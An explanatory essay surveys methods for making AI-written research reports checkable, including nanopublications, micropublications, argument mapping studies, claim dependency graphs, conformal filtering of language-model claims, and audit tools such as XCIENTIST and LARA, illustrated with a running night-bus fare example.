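Language models now produce nanopublications as well. The provenance of one record in the Nanopub Registry lists a preprint as the source and attributes the claim to an agent called "llm-kg". Knowledge Pixels, a company that develops nanopublication software, offers a "Nanopub Agent Skill" for AI agents. *Stackable Citation Knowledge* (Fouilloux, 2026) describes a paper on climate and biodiversity research published as 21 nanopublications. It treats made-up output from language models and checking after publication as open problems, and argues that readers should be able to distinguish unchecked claims from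 those that an author has confirmed or another team has replicated. This matters because a signature shows who published a claim, not whether anyone checked it.

### Micropublications: adding the argument

Clark, Ciccarese and Goble (2013), in *Micropublications*, objected that nanopublications contain a statement but not the evidence for it. The nanopublication guidelines at the time included a part called "Support", but it held details such as species and cell type for filtering search results. Clark and colleagues accepted that a bare statement may be enough for a settled fact, such as that mosquitoes transmit malaria. But scientists in the late nineteenth century would have needed to see the evidence before believing it.

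A micropublication can be as simple as a statement and the name of whoever made it. It can also include the whole argument, with other statements, data and methods joined by the relations "supports" and "challenges". For example, the main claim of one paper is that the drug rapamycin can slow or block a form of Alzheimer's disease in mice by inhibiting a protein called mTOR. Measurements from treated and untreated mice support the claim, and a description of the memory test supports the measurements. References to earlier papers support the assumptions that rapamycin inhibits mTOR and that these mice are a reasonable model of the disease. If someone challenged the memory test, the micropublication would show this as an indirect challenge to the main claim.

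This would suit the night bus report much better than separate nanopublications. C1 and C3 would support C4. Anyone who knew about the metro closure could add it as a challenge to C4 and, through C4, to C5. The council would then see the dispute beside the claim.

But "supports" can make an argument look stronger than it is. Clark and colleagues define it as transitive, so if A supports B and B supports C, then A supports C. The counter log supports C2, C2 supports C3, and so on up to C5. By this rule, a log from one bus supports the claim that cheaper fares would fill every night line. The chain helps readers find the original data, but they still have to judge each step.

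The formats differ less than they did in 2013, because people can now publish relations between claims as nanopublications. *Living Literature Reviews* (Wijkstra, Lek and colleagues, 2021) did this for a review of research on sharing news through social media. Of the 31 records linking its claims, 84% marked two claims only as related in meaning, and 6% marked them as conflicting. Argument maps, covered in the next section, show such relations as diagrams for people to read.

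### What software and readers gain

Software can use these records to answer questions that would otherwise take a lot of reading. For example, Wijkstra and colleagues could calculate that, among the review's statements from studies of known size, 44% came from studies with more than 1,000 participants. They also suggest that when two claims conflict, the one supported by more papers and authors is more likely to be true. Relying on these counts is risky because authors often copy claims from other papers. Clark and colleagues cite an analysis of over 300 papers on a muscle disorder in which some statements presented as facts turned out to have no supporting evidence.

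There is much less evidence that nanopublications help people. Wijkstra and colleagues showed 22 students and academics the original review and three versions that included newer findings. Half preferred a version with the latest figures in the text and the original ones in pop-up notes, 36% preferred the reverse, and only 5% preferred the original. The researchers recruited participants from their own contacts and mailing lists and asked them to rate their satisfaction, but didn't measure how quickly they read or whether they noticed errors. An ordinary database could have supplied the same pop-up notes, so the ratings provide little evidence about nanopublications themselves.

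One participant asked whether the new numbers were correct and whether anyone had peer-reviewed them. The provenance could show who added a number and which study it came from, but the participant would still have to open the study to check the number.

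## Argument mapping: what training and reading studies measured

An argument map is a diagram of the reasoning behind a conclusion. Like a micropublication, it records how statements support or challenge each other, but its main purpose is to help people follow and discuss an argument. A map of an AI-generated report could show the steps between claims, which a list of separately checked claims leaves out. Most research on maps has involved university students, and the best-known studies taught them to make maps. Readers of a report would instead get a ready-made map, and there is much less evidence that this helps.

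### How to build a map

*Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking* describes the method Twardy taught to first-year students at the University of Melbourne. The conclusion goes in a box at the top, with the supporting claims underneath. Those claims can have support of their own, so the map continues downwards until it reaches claims the mapmaker accepts without further argument.

A single reason often contains several claims. "Socrates is human" supports "Socrates is mortal" only together with "All humans are mortal", so both claims go under one arrow. Such claims are called co-premises, and if one fails, the whole reason fails. Separate reasons get separate arrows, because one can still support the conclusion if another fails. Confusing co-premises with separate reasons was the most common mistake Twardy's students made.

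Writers usually leave some premises out, and a mapmaker has to add them. Twardy's students put these premises in square brackets. The maps in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) give them a dashed border. Those maps also use green for reasons and red for objections, and a thicker line can show a stronger reason.

Two simple checks help to find missing premises. Neil Thomason, who also taught with maps, devised them:

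- **Rabbit Rule:** every meaningful term in a conclusion must also appear in each separate reason for it. You can't conclude something about rabbits if you haven't mentioned rabbits.
- **Holding Hands:** every meaningful term in a premise must also appear in the conclusion or in another premise of the same reason.

### The night bus as a map

The checks work well on the night bus report. C4 is the claim that the fare cut caused the rise in boardings. The fare cut appears in C1 and the rise in C3, but the word "caused" appears in neither, so C4 breaks the Rabbit Rule. C5 is about all night lines, which don't appear in C4. Each step needs another premise, shown here in square brackets.

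- **C5: Cutting fares on all night lines would raise boardings by about 20%.**
  - *Because* the fare cut caused the 20% rise on this line (C4), and [passengers on the other lines would respond in the same way].
    - *C4, because* the council cut the fare on 1 March (C1), boardings then rose by 20% (C3), and [nothing else caused the rise].
      - *C3, because* mean nightly boardings were 400 in February and 480 in April (C2).
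      - *However,* a metro line closed in April, which could have sent passengers to the bus. This is an objection to [nothing else caused the rise].

The missing assumption now has its own box, so the council can see what the metro closure calls into question. The checks can prompt someone to ask what else changed between February and April, but they can't reveal that the metro line closed.

A map of the council's decision could also include the lost revenue. Twardy maps an editorial which argues that Australia should set up safe injecting rooms because they reduce deaths among heroin addicts. One premise he adds is that the rooms wouldn't have other significant social costs. If the top box of the night bus map were "The council should cut fares on all night lines", a careful mapmaker would add a similar premise about cost, and the fall in nightly revenue would be an objection to that premise.

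A bad argument can pass both checks. In Twardy's example, a crust of bread is better than nothing, and nothing is better than a steak, so a crust of bread is better than a steak. The terms match, but "nothing" changes meaning between the premises. A mapmaker could also fill the gap below C4 with "[Whenever boardings rise after a fare cut, the fare cut caused the rise]", which satisfies the Rabbit Rule but is plainly false. Twardy found that students often made the hidden premise too strong, which is unfair to the argument's author.

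Some students also misread what the arrows mean. One class mapped a textbook argument that used a study as evidence for a theory that people often act against their stated beliefs. In 1930, a researcher visited about 250 American restaurants and hotels with two Chinese friends, and all but one served them. Six months later, nearly all of the 130 or so that answered a survey said they wouldn't accept Chinese customers. Most of the students drew the map the wrong way round, with the theory as a reason to believe the results, because they confused explaining a fact with giving evidence for it. The same mistake is easy to make with the night bus, because the fare cut may explain the rise, but the rise is part of the evidence for C4.

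Argument mapping is slow even for experienced people. Twardy estimates that a two-paragraph argument takes at least half an hour to map, and he needed over an hour for one by the philosopher David Hume that he already knew well.

### The Princeton seminar

The study by Cullen and colleagues is the strongest of the training studies described here because it had a control group and used a well-established test. Between 2013 and 2017, a total of 105 first-year students at Princeton took a 12-week seminar on mapping, in seven groups of fifteen. In class, they worked in twos and threes, mapping passages from philosophy papers such as Judith Jarvis Thomson's "A Defense of Abortion". They also spent about five and a half hours a week on problem sets. For the first four weeks they filled in the blanks in partly finished maps, and after that they made their own. Instructors commented on drafts and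 gave every student written feedback each week.

The seminar students and a control group of 56 other first-year students took a Logical Reasoning test at the start and end of the semester. The test, from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, looked very different from the seminar's exercises. Half the students took form A first and half took form B first, in case one was easier. On average, seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly the second time, and control students answered 0.48 more.

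The researchers report the difference as Cohen's d, which divides it by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary:

d = (2.6 − 0.48) / 2.9 ≈ 0.7

The 2.9 is the combined standard deviation of the two groups' gains, calculated here from the published figures. The paper's more exact value for d is 0.71, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.37 to 1.04, so the data are consistent with an effect anywhere from fairly small to very large. If gains follow a bell curve, a d of 0.71 means the average seminar student improved more than about 76% of the control students.

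The effect size of 0.71 comes from dividing the seminar's advantage of 2.1 questions by the standard deviation of gains. First-test scores varied more, and dividing by their standard deviation of 4.1 gives about 0.5. The control students also started with higher scores (17.4 against 15.9), and students with low first scores tended to improve more. When the researchers adjusted for this, the advantage fell to 1.5 questions, which is still worthwhile but less impressive than a reader would expect from 0.71.

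In one semester, the researchers also compared essays by 15 seminar students with 44 from a large introductory philosophy course. Both groups had the same readings and topics. A grader scored the essays on nine-point scales without knowing who had written them or what the study was testing.

| | Seminar | Lecture course |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Accuracy in presenting the arguments | 6.9 | 5.5 |
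| Understanding of the arguments | 7.5 | 5.8 |

For the three scores combined, d was 0.87, with an interval of 0.26 to 1.48. This result is more relevant to report readers because it concerns understanding real arguments. But it is based on only 15 seminar students and one grader, and without an essay from the start of the semester, we can't tell whether the groups already differed.

**The researchers couldn't assign students to the groups at random.** Students had to apply for the seminar, so they may have been keener than average. Cullen and colleagues reduced this problem by recruiting most of the control group from students who had been interested in the seminar but hadn't got a place, and the groups planned to study similar subjects. But the control students had little reason to try hard on a second test, and most took part for $20.

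**The control students had no training in analysing arguments.** The seminar students had small classes, hours of practice and weekly personal feedback, which might have helped even without diagrams. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the gain came from the maps. A fairer test of mapping would give the control group the same texts, practice and feedback, but have them analyse the arguments in prose.

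### The Melbourne courses

The Princeton study followed earlier work at the University of Melbourne, where Tim van Gelder had developed a course and software for argument mapping. *Cultivating Expertise in Informal Reasoning* (van Gelder, Bissett and Cumming, 2004) reports results for 232 students who took the course in 2002 or 2003. Their average score on the California Critical Thinking Skills Test rose from 18.8 to 22.4 out of 34. The gain was 0.80 of the test's standard deviation, with an interval of 0.66 to 0.94.

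There was no control group, so some of the gain would have happened anyway. The researchers estimate from other studies that students improve by about 0.3 in a semester without special training, which leaves about 0.5 attributable to the course.

They also recorded how long students used the mapping software. Students who practised more improved more, but the correlation was only 0.31, so differences in practice time could account for only about 10% of the variation in gains. Keener students may also have practised more and learned more for reasons other than the practice.

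Twardy tested whether the results depended on van Gelder's enthusiasm. He was a sceptical outsider with little teaching experience, and took over the lectures for a class of about 135 students. They still gained 0.72, which makes it unlikely that van Gelder's teaching was the main cause. Twardy compared this gain with those in other university courses, which were typically about 0.3, but those courses had different students, teachers and materials.

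Twardy's argument has a similar weakness to the night bus report. His students used maps but also did a lot of structured practice, just as the council cut the fare in the same period that the metro line closed. Twardy ends his paper with a map of his own case for mapping. In it, he lists the teacher, the text and the method as the likely differences between courses, rules out the first two, and treats mapping as the method. The map therefore has no separate box for practice that a reader could challenge. He discusses practice in the body of the paper, where he suspects that mapping matters more but admits he could be wrong.

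There were more studies by 2015 but still no large randomised trial, according to van Gelder's *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (2015). He pooled 26 studies that tested students before and after a one-semester course that used argument mapping. Many were unpublished, and he describes the analysis as work in progress. The table compares his results with figures from other researchers' reviews.

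| What students did for a semester | Average gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Courses that used mapping (26 studies) | About 0.7 |
| The most intensive of these (15 studies) | 0.85 |
| Critical-thinking courses in general | 0.34 |
| Ordinary university study | 0.11 |

Mapping courses look about twice as effective as other critical-thinking courses, but the figures come from different studies, with different students and tests. The benchmarks are also uncertain. In 2004, van Gelder and colleagues put the gain from an ordinary semester at 0.3, nearly three times the figure in the last row.

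The California test may overstate the gains. Cullen and colleagues cite research in which students took both that test and the LSAT questions, and gained only a third as much on the LSAT questions. They also point out that the California test's two forms share some identical or nearly identical questions, so students may do better the second time partly because they recognise some of the questions.

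### Reading a map that someone else made

These courses took a whole semester, but a council member might have ten minutes to read a report. Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2013), in *An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory*, ran three experiments closer to this situation. Their participants were first-year university students who had attended one introductory lecture on argument mapping.

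In the first experiment, 131 students spent ten minutes studying arguments for and against the claim that computers can think. The researchers randomly assigned them to read the arguments either as ordinary text or in maps, with 30 statements in each version. Some students worked in a lecture hall and others alone. They then recalled the reasons and objections for particular statements. In a comprehension test, they judged whether each of 12 statements supported or opposed the main claim.

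The second experiment used arguments of 30 or 50 statements on a different topic, whether aggression has biological causes. The 286 students had 15 minutes to study, and 199 of them returned a week later for another test.

| Test | Text | Map |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | | |
| Recall, lecture hall (out of 28) | 5.8 | 8.0 |
| Recall, alone (out of 28) | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Comprehension, lecture hall (out of 12) | 7.1 | 6.6 |
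| Comprehension, alone (out of 12) | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| **Experiment 2** (recall out of 24) | | |
| 30 statements, immediately | 7.8 | 10.8 |
| 30 statements, a week later | 6.3 | 7.6 |
| 50 statements, immediately | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| 50 statements, a week later | 3.9 | 4.1 |

In both experiments, students remembered more from maps than from text immediately after studying them. A week later, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Map readers scored slightly lower on comprehension, although the difference could easily be chance. Guessing would have given an average score of 6, so neither group seems to have understood the argument well, and a test this hard might miss a real benefit.

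Students remembered less of the longer arguments in either format. The immediate advantage of maps was 3.1 points for arguments with 30 statements and 1.2 points for those with 50, though this difference wasn't statistically significant. Dwyer and colleagues had expected maps to help most with the longer arguments, which have more structure to keep track of. Size could be a problem for AI reports. Each discovery Kosmos writes up contains 25 claims on average, not counting unstated assumptions, so a map of several discoveries would exceed 50 boxes.

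In the third experiment, which made reading more active, all 136 students received the same text about an American court decision on the right to bear arms. One group filled in 12 empty boxes in a map, another filled in 12 blank lines in an indented outline, and the third took notes on a blank page. Average recall was 9.4 out of 24 for the map group, 7.8 for the outline group and 4.8 for the notes group. The map and outline groups both recalled significantly more than the notes group, but did not differ significantly from each other.

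Dwyer and colleagues conclude that arranging the statements in levels may matter more than the diagram itself. That seems plausible and would be useful for reports, since an indented outline is easier to produce than a diagram and fits on an ordinary page. However, the note-takers had no ready-made structure to complete, so the experiment doesn't show that maps or outlines work better than notes that students have organised equally well.

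None of the three experiments tested whether a map helps readers find a mistake in an argument. Students scored points on the recall test for remembering which reason went with which statement, even if the reason was bad. A council member could do well on such a test by remembering that C1 and C3 support C4, and still believe C4. A more relevant experiment would give one group a flawed argument as text and another group the same argument as a map, then count how many readers in each group noticed the flaw.

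The students also had years of experience with text and less than an hour of training in maps. Dwyer and colleagues think more training might improve comprehension and longer-term memory. But if readers need a course before a map helps them, maps won't be much use in reports for the general public.

### The 2025 review

*Charting the field*, a review published in November 2025, covers 45 studies of argument maps and similar diagrams in higher education. Only 13 had more than 100 participants, and 26 had fewer than 50. Thirty-four were quasi-experiments, which usually compare groups that weren't formed at random. The studies measured different things, including essays, course grades and the quality of the maps, so their results are hard to combine.

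The review cautiously concludes that these tools are likely to help in some teaching settings, and calls for large randomised trials. That seems fair for teaching, but the review covered only higher education, so its conclusion doesn't extend to reports for readers outside a classroom. Its searches date from February 2024, and it didn't formally rate the quality of each study.

The review also overstates the Melbourne result, attributing a 20% improvement in students' scores to argument mapping. The scores rose by about that much, but van Gelder and colleagues had no control group and attributed over a third of the gain to ordinary progress. If a report repeated this claim and cited the review, a checker would probably mark it as supported.

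### Intelligence analysts

Professional analysts are more like the people who would use a research report at work. *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning*, by Davies, Barnett and van Gelder, mentions studies that tested intelligence analysts before and after mapping courses. These studies, too, are about training.

A larger project at the University of Melbourne, SWARM, developed an online platform on which groups of analysts reason together and write reports. The project received up to US$19 million from the research arm of the US intelligence community, according to the university's magazine, Pursuit. In *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques*, van Gelder, Kruger and colleagues set out to test whether groups of professional analysts produce better-reasoned reports on the platform than with their usual methods. In *The SWARM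 Platform*, the university claims that the system improved the quality of analysis by more than one standard deviation "in the right conditions".

That would be a very large gain, but it wouldn't be evidence for argument maps, because SWARM encourages natural debate and doesn't make analysts put their arguments into a formal logical structure (Route Fifty, *Building machine parts for intelligence analysts*, 2017). The platform also combines discussion, group work and joint drafting, any of which could improve a report. The claim comes from the team that built the system, and "the right conditions" could exclude a lot of ordinary work.

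*Argument mapping in intelligence analysis* recommends that analysts start with analysis of competing hypotheses, a method for judging several possible explanations against the same evidence. They can then map each main hypothesis separately. This would suit the night bus report, because starting a map from "The fare cut caused the rise" makes it easy to look only for evidence about fares. Comparing the fare cut with other explanations first would give the council a better chance of finding the metro closure.

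### Maps drawn by language models

Language models could make maps practical for reports by doing the slow work of drawing them. The 2025 review lists AI among the subjects for future research on mapping tools. The difficulties Twardy's students had suggest what to test. In one exercise, they disagreed even about the conclusion of a two-sentence letter. Its writer mocked the idea that Shakespeare was Italian because he set so many plays in Italy by asking whether Isaac Asimov, who set most of his novels in space, was a Martian.

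A model could make similar mistakes, and a tidy diagram might hide them. If it drew C1 and C3 as separate reasons for C4, the map would show the rise in boardings as evidence for the effect of the fare cut even if the fare never changed. If it left out the assumption that nothing else caused the rise, the map would have no box where the council could question that assumption. A useful trial would therefore compare the model's maps with maps by trained people, and measure whether readers find more errors with the model's maps than with the text alone.

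## Recording which claims depend on which

An argument map helps people see how claims depend on each other. A claim registry stores those dependencies as data, so when one claim fails, software can find the other claims that need to be rechecked. Without such a record, deleting an unsupported claim from a report can leave a later recommendation without its main reason.

### A cosmology paper that lists its claims

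*Universal distance modes from DESI BAO and Type Ia supernovae* (Zaldarriaga, 2026) comes with a claim registry. The paper is about DESI, a survey that measures distances to galaxies. The DESI team had reported evidence that dark energy, which speeds up the expansion of the universe, changes over time. The strength of this evidence was 2.8 to 3.9σ (standard deviations), depending on which supernova data the team included. Zaldarriaga argues that most of it comes from a simpler disagreement. DESI's distances imply a slightly lower density of matter than does the cosmic microwave background (CMB), the oldest light in the universe.

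Zaldarriaga used Claude Code, an AI coding agent, for both the calculations and the draft, starting from older calculations. The paper won't go to a journal, so nobody will formally review it.

Each claim in the registry has an identifier, a statement, and pointers to the figures, stored numbers and code that support it and to the other claims it depends on. The paper describes these fields but doesn't include an example entry. The entry below is reconstructed from the paper's text, and its identifier and dependency are guesses.

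| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | bao-matter-tension |
| Statement | DESI's distances point to a lower matter density than the CMB does, a difference of 2.2σ. |
| Figures | Plot of the values the CMB predicts, with DESI's value marked |
| Stored numbers | +2.2 |
| Code | Script that calculates the numbers in the paper |
| Depends on | The claim that one combination of the distances measures almost nothing but the matter density |

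Every number in the paper's source file also has a key, which leads to a stored value and to the line of code that calculates it. Rebuilding the paper recalculates the stored values, so a mistyped or outdated number is easy to detect. However, this checks only whether the text matches the code, so it would not catch a number calculated from the wrong data.

The 2.2σ disagreement also depends on the standard model's value for how strongly matter between us and the CMB smooths the signal by bending its light. When Zaldarriaga let that strength vary, the disagreement fell to 1.1σ. A registry can warn readers about such an assumption only if someone has entered it.

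Unrecorded differences in method can cause similar trouble between papers. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right but couldn't be compared because of the methods they had used. Lan and colleagues call for auditing systems that track the assumptions, experiments and other claims each claim depends on, though they haven't tested one.

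### The night bus report as a graph

A claim dependency graph represents claims as points and draws an arrow from each claim to whatever rests on it. The night bus report would look like this:

- The council minutes lead to C1 (the fare cut).
- The counter log leads to C2 (the average boardings), which leads to C3 (the 20% rise).
- C1, C3 and the assumption that nothing else caused the rise lead to C4 (the fare cut caused it).
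- C4 and the assumption that passengers on other lines would respond in the same way lead to C5 (cheaper fares would work on every night line).

If the council hears about the metro closure and rejects C4, software can follow the arrow forward from C4 and mark C5 for review. It doesn't mark C1 to C3, because they don't depend on C4. If the passenger counter were faulty, C2 would fail instead, and the software would mark C3, C4 and C5. In either case C5 loses its support but could still be true, and a trial on the other lines might show that it is.

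Arrows alone don't show whether a claim needs all of its premises or just one of them. In *Dependency Graphs of Mathematical Arguments*, Park (2026) proposes storing each step as a separate record that lists a claim and the premises that together support it. A second record for the same claim represents an alternative argument. If the council had also cut fares on randomly chosen lines and seen boardings rise only there, C4 would have a second record and could still be supported despite the metro closure.

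Park also suggests two measures of an argument's size. Depth is the number of arrows in the longest chain leading to a claim, and bulk is the number of arrows in all the chains leading to it, counting shared ones once. C5 has a depth of 4 and a bulk of 8. Splitting the claims more finely could change both numbers, so they describe one written version of the argument. Park's paper is a proposal for mathematical proofs and reports no experiments.

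### How errors accumulate

A conclusion can be quite uncertain even if each of its premises looks safe. Suppose a conclusion needs ten independent premises, each with a 95% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

so there is about a 40% chance that at least one is wrong.

Redundant support can reduce this risk. If the ten premises form two separate arguments of five, and either argument is enough, the chance that at least one has no false premise is

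1 − (1 − 0.95⁵)² ≈ 0.95

The table shows how much of this benefit disappears when the two arguments share premises.

| Support for the conclusion | Chance that it holds |
|---|---|
| One argument that needs ten premises | 60% |
| Two arguments of five premises, with none in common | 95% |
| Two arguments of five premises, with one in common | 92% |
| Two arguments that use the same five premises | 77% |

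Counting citations can therefore overstate the support for a conclusion. Zaldarriaga gives an example from cosmology. Nearly all current analyses that rely on the CMB use the same Planck satellite measurement of how much of the CMB's light was scattered on its way to us. An error in that measurement would affect them all, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

Shared sources can also make a long argument more reliable than the simple calculation suggests. If all ten premises come from the counter log, and the only real doubt is whether the counter worked, they will be right or wrong together. The chance that all ten are right is then close to 95%, even though the conclusion depends on every one.

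These calculations cover only the premises, not the inference from them to the conclusion.

### Conformal filtering: removing claims with a stated error rate

Conformal filtering removes the least certain claims from an answer until the remaining text meets a chosen standard of reliability. Mohri and Hashimoto applied it to language models in 2024. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a version for systems that search several times, using what they find to write the next search. It works as follows:

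1. Split a set of example answers into atomic claims and label each claim as supported or unsupported.
2. Give every claim a score. Rehman and Yeh use R(c) = max(0, max_d [sim(x, d) × sim(c, d)]), where c is the claim, x is the question, d is a retrieved document and sim measures how similar two texts are in meaning. A claim scores highly if it resembles a document that also resembles the question.
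3. For each example answer, find the lowest threshold that removes all its unsupported claims. Suppose its claims score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and only the one with 0.6 is unsupported. The threshold must be just above 0.6, which also removes the supported claim with 0.4.
4. Sort the thresholds from lowest to highest. With n examples and a tolerated error rate of α, choose the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 30 examples and a target of 90%, this is the 28th.
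5. Remove every claim in a new answer that scores below the chosen threshold.

The guarantee is that, on average, at least 90% of filtered answers will contain no unsupported claim. It doesn't mean that 90% of the claims in a particular answer are supported. The guarantee holds only if the labels are correct and new answers are similar to the examples.

Rehman and Yeh tested two models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini, on 60 questions from each of three datasets. They repeatedly split each set of 60 in half, using 30 questions to set the threshold and 30 to test it. Before filtering, 56–76% of answers were fully supported. Filtering raised this to 89–91% with a target of 90%, and to 96–97% with a target of 95%.

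The method met or nearly met its targets, but mostly by deleting text. An answer with no claims left counts as fully supported, because it contains nothing unsupported. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini on two of the datasets.

| Dataset | Target | Claims kept | Answers with any claims left | Share of those answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 80% | 81.4% | 92.6% | 80.7% |
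| | 90% | 60.3% | 78.0% | 89.5% |
| | 95% | 31.1% | 48.4% | 95.1% |
| Natural Questions | 80% | 44.7% | 64.6% | 70.3% |
| | 90% | 19.7% | 32.0% | 73.9% |
| | 95% | 4.4% | 9.7% | 71.7% |

On TriviaQA, stricter filtering produced fewer but better answers. On Natural Questions, the strictest setting deleted over 95% of the claims, and the remaining answers were hardly more reliable than those at the loosest setting.

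The small number of examples probably explains part of the loss. With 30 examples and a target of 95%, the formula in step 4 selects the 30th threshold, which is the highest. A single bad example therefore determines how much the method deletes from every new answer. With more examples, the method might delete less.

Another weakness is that the same model wrote the answers and labeled which claims were supported, so the guarantee applies only to support as labeled by that model. The score also measures similarity, so a false claim such as "The council cut the fare from $3 to $1" could score well because it closely resembles the correct sentence in the minutes.

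### Keeping a conclusion with its premises

Filtering claims one by one can remove a premise and leave the conclusion. In the night bus report, C4 could score just below the threshold and C5 just above it. The council would then read that cheaper fares would raise boardings on every night line, with no reason given.

Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026), in *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, trace this problem to Mohri and Hashimoto's definition of a factual answer as one whose claims are all correct. That definition may be enough for a biography, but a reasoned answer also has to show why its conclusion follows.

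Rubin-Toles and colleagues proposed a stricter standard in 2025, called coherent factuality. Mo and colleagues describe the method as building a graph of which claims follow from which, then filtering it so that a claim can stay only if every claim it depends on also stays. C5 could therefore stay only if C1, C2, C3 and C4 did too. Labelled examples still determine the threshold, but an example now passes only if the remaining claims are correct and each follows from the ones before it.

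One version of the method also adjusts a claim's score according to the claims that rest on it:

adjusted score = (1 − β) × own score + β × median score of the claims that rest on it

With β = 0.5, if C4 scores 0.4 and C5 scores 0.8, C4's adjusted score is 0.6. This helps keep chains of reasoning intact, but it can also keep a weak premise because the conclusion drawn from it has a high score.

Coherent factuality suits mathematics better than most reports. C4 doesn't strictly follow from C1 and C3, and it wouldn't from a good randomised trial either, so a strict checker would reject it in both cases. The method also needs a reasonably accurate dependency graph. Mo and colleagues object that the true dependencies may not be available in practice, and their own method relies on approximate graphs produced by Claude.

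Their method checks each step while the model is writing. In one physics example, a model writes that the normal force does work on an object moving along a slope. This is false because the normal force, the slope's push on the object, is at a right angle to the object's motion. The system drops the false step and writes a new one from the steps it has already accepted.

Mo and colleagues report modest results. They scored 50.1% on PhyX, a set of physics problems, only 0.3 points above DeepSeek-R1's 49.8%, though they claim to "substantially" outperform other models. Their lead over GPT-4 is larger, but the paper gives GPT-4's score as 45.8% in one place and 43.5% in another. They also report that 91.7% of outputs were scientifically valid, against a target of 90%.

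### XCIENTIST: did the study test what it claims?

Three other projects from 2026 use recorded dependencies to control which claims may appear in a report or decision. Their evaluations cover research records, software and design rules, but not whether readers find more errors.

*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes XCIENTIST, an AI system that reads papers, proposes a new method, tests it and writes a report. It is designed to prevent "claim drift", where a report's claims no longer match its sources, code or experiments. In one project, the system was meant to add a correction to an existing traffic forecasting model. Its first attempt replaced the model instead and performed worse. Without a record of the change, a reader could have taken the poor result as evidence against the correction.

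XCIENTIST links passages from earlier papers to the design choices they inspired. Before each experiment, it writes a "validation contract" that lists the comparison to run, the changes to make and the files to produce. Separate validators check the results before the project continues. Software can confirm that a file exists or that a test ran, but someone still has to judge whether the comparison was fair and whether a source supports a design choice.

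Wang and colleagues compared XCIENTIST with three other AI research systems on three projects. For each claim, their automated audit checked up to three things: whether the cited source supports the idea, whether the code matches the described method, and whether the experiments support the conclusion. An AI model with web access then rechecked anything the audit couldn't verify. The table shows the totals of the published counts.

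| System | Answers checked | Confirmed mismatches | Could not verify | Mismatches after second look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 | 26 | 4 (1.1%) |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 | 56 | 9 (8.1%) |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 | 65 | 16 (14.4%) |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 | 51 | 23 (18.9%) |

The paper's main measure counts both mismatches and unverifiable answers, and XCIENTIST had the lowest rate in all nine comparisons. Most of that advantage comes from better records. In the first audit, confirmed mismatches were about as rare for EvoScientist as for XCIENTIST. The second look suggests that XCIENTIST's claims were also more accurate, although the systems made different claims and XCIENTIST's developers ran the comparison.

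People reviewed 20 selected answers and changed six of the automated labels, all to "supported". The reviewers could look for evidence that the automated audit hadn't seen, so these changes don't prove that the audit was too strict. The study also doesn't show whether the linked passages, the contracts or some other part of XCIENTIST caused the difference.

The records can at least stop a report from claiming too much. In another project, XCIENTIST's memory system for AI agents raised a score for answer quality from 0.306 to 0.391 and used 64% less text. However, the tests needed to isolate some of its components were missing, so the evidence supports a claim about the whole system but not about those components.

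### LARA: a language for claims and objections

LARA is a formal language for writing down claims, evidence, assumptions and objections so that software can work out which claims stand. He and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Natural Language*, designed it mainly for AI research agents. The checker gives each claim one of four statuses:

- **Justified:** at least one complete argument for the claim survives every objection.
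- **Defeated:** the claim has complete arguments, but objections defeat all of them.
- **Contested:** no argument for the claim wins, but at least one remains undecided.
- **Gap:** the claim has no complete argument.

In He and Liu's main example, a new method scores 0.74 on a test and an older one scores 0.71. One claim is that 0.71 is less than 0.74, and the other is that the new method improves accuracy. For the second claim, the rules require answers to three questions, including whether the improvement holds on other data. At first that question has no answer, so the argument is incomplete and the claim counts as a gap. He and Liu then add the missing evidence, along with an objection based on an experiment in which the improvement disappeared. The accuracy claim becomes defeated, but the claim about the two numbers remains justified.

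LARA could handle the night bus report in a similar way. Arithmetic would justify C3. The rules for causal claims could require an answer to "Did anything else change at the same time?", and C4 would be a gap until the report included one. If the answer was no and someone then entered the metro closure as an objection, C4 would be defeated, and so would the argument for C5, which depends on C4. Listing the closure only as evidence would have no effect, because the checker counts only declared objections.

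The checker reports the evidence that each verdict depends on and always gives the same result for the same input. It doesn't establish that the evidence is accurate, that the rules test for the right things or that the formal version of a claim means the same as the English one. He and Liu have tested the checker on 673 inputs that should produce a verdict and 66 malformed ones, and have proved many of its properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. This is good evidence that the software follows its rules, but little evidence about whether scientists could write good rules for their own fields.

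### Argument graphs for certification

Moghaddam (2026), in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, proposes a similar gatekeeper for official decisions, such as whether someone qualifies for a public benefit. A language model drafts an argument as a graph of claims, rules, evidence, assumptions, inferences and uncertainties. Software then adds the graph to the official record only if it passes five checks:

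1. Every claim has a link to evidence, or a label saying that it is an assumption and needs a person's approval.
2. All the evidence comes from approved sources.
3. The argument includes every step that the rules require.
4. No claims contradict each other unless the graph shows the conflict.
5. The record shows which model, instructions and sources produced each AI-written part, and what people changed.

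If a check fails, the system explains why and tries again, with human corrections if necessary. The third check could catch some omissions. If the council required every fare proposal to include its effect on revenue, the night bus report couldn't enter the record until it dealt with the lost revenue.

Moghaddam argues that the first check keeps unsupported claims out of the record unless a person reviews them. But as described, the check tests only whether a claim has a link to approved evidence, not whether the evidence supports the claim. C4, for example, could pass with a link to the council minutes. The evaluation consists of design guarantees and worked examples, so it doesn't show how often people using such a system would notice that the linked evidence doesn't support a claim.

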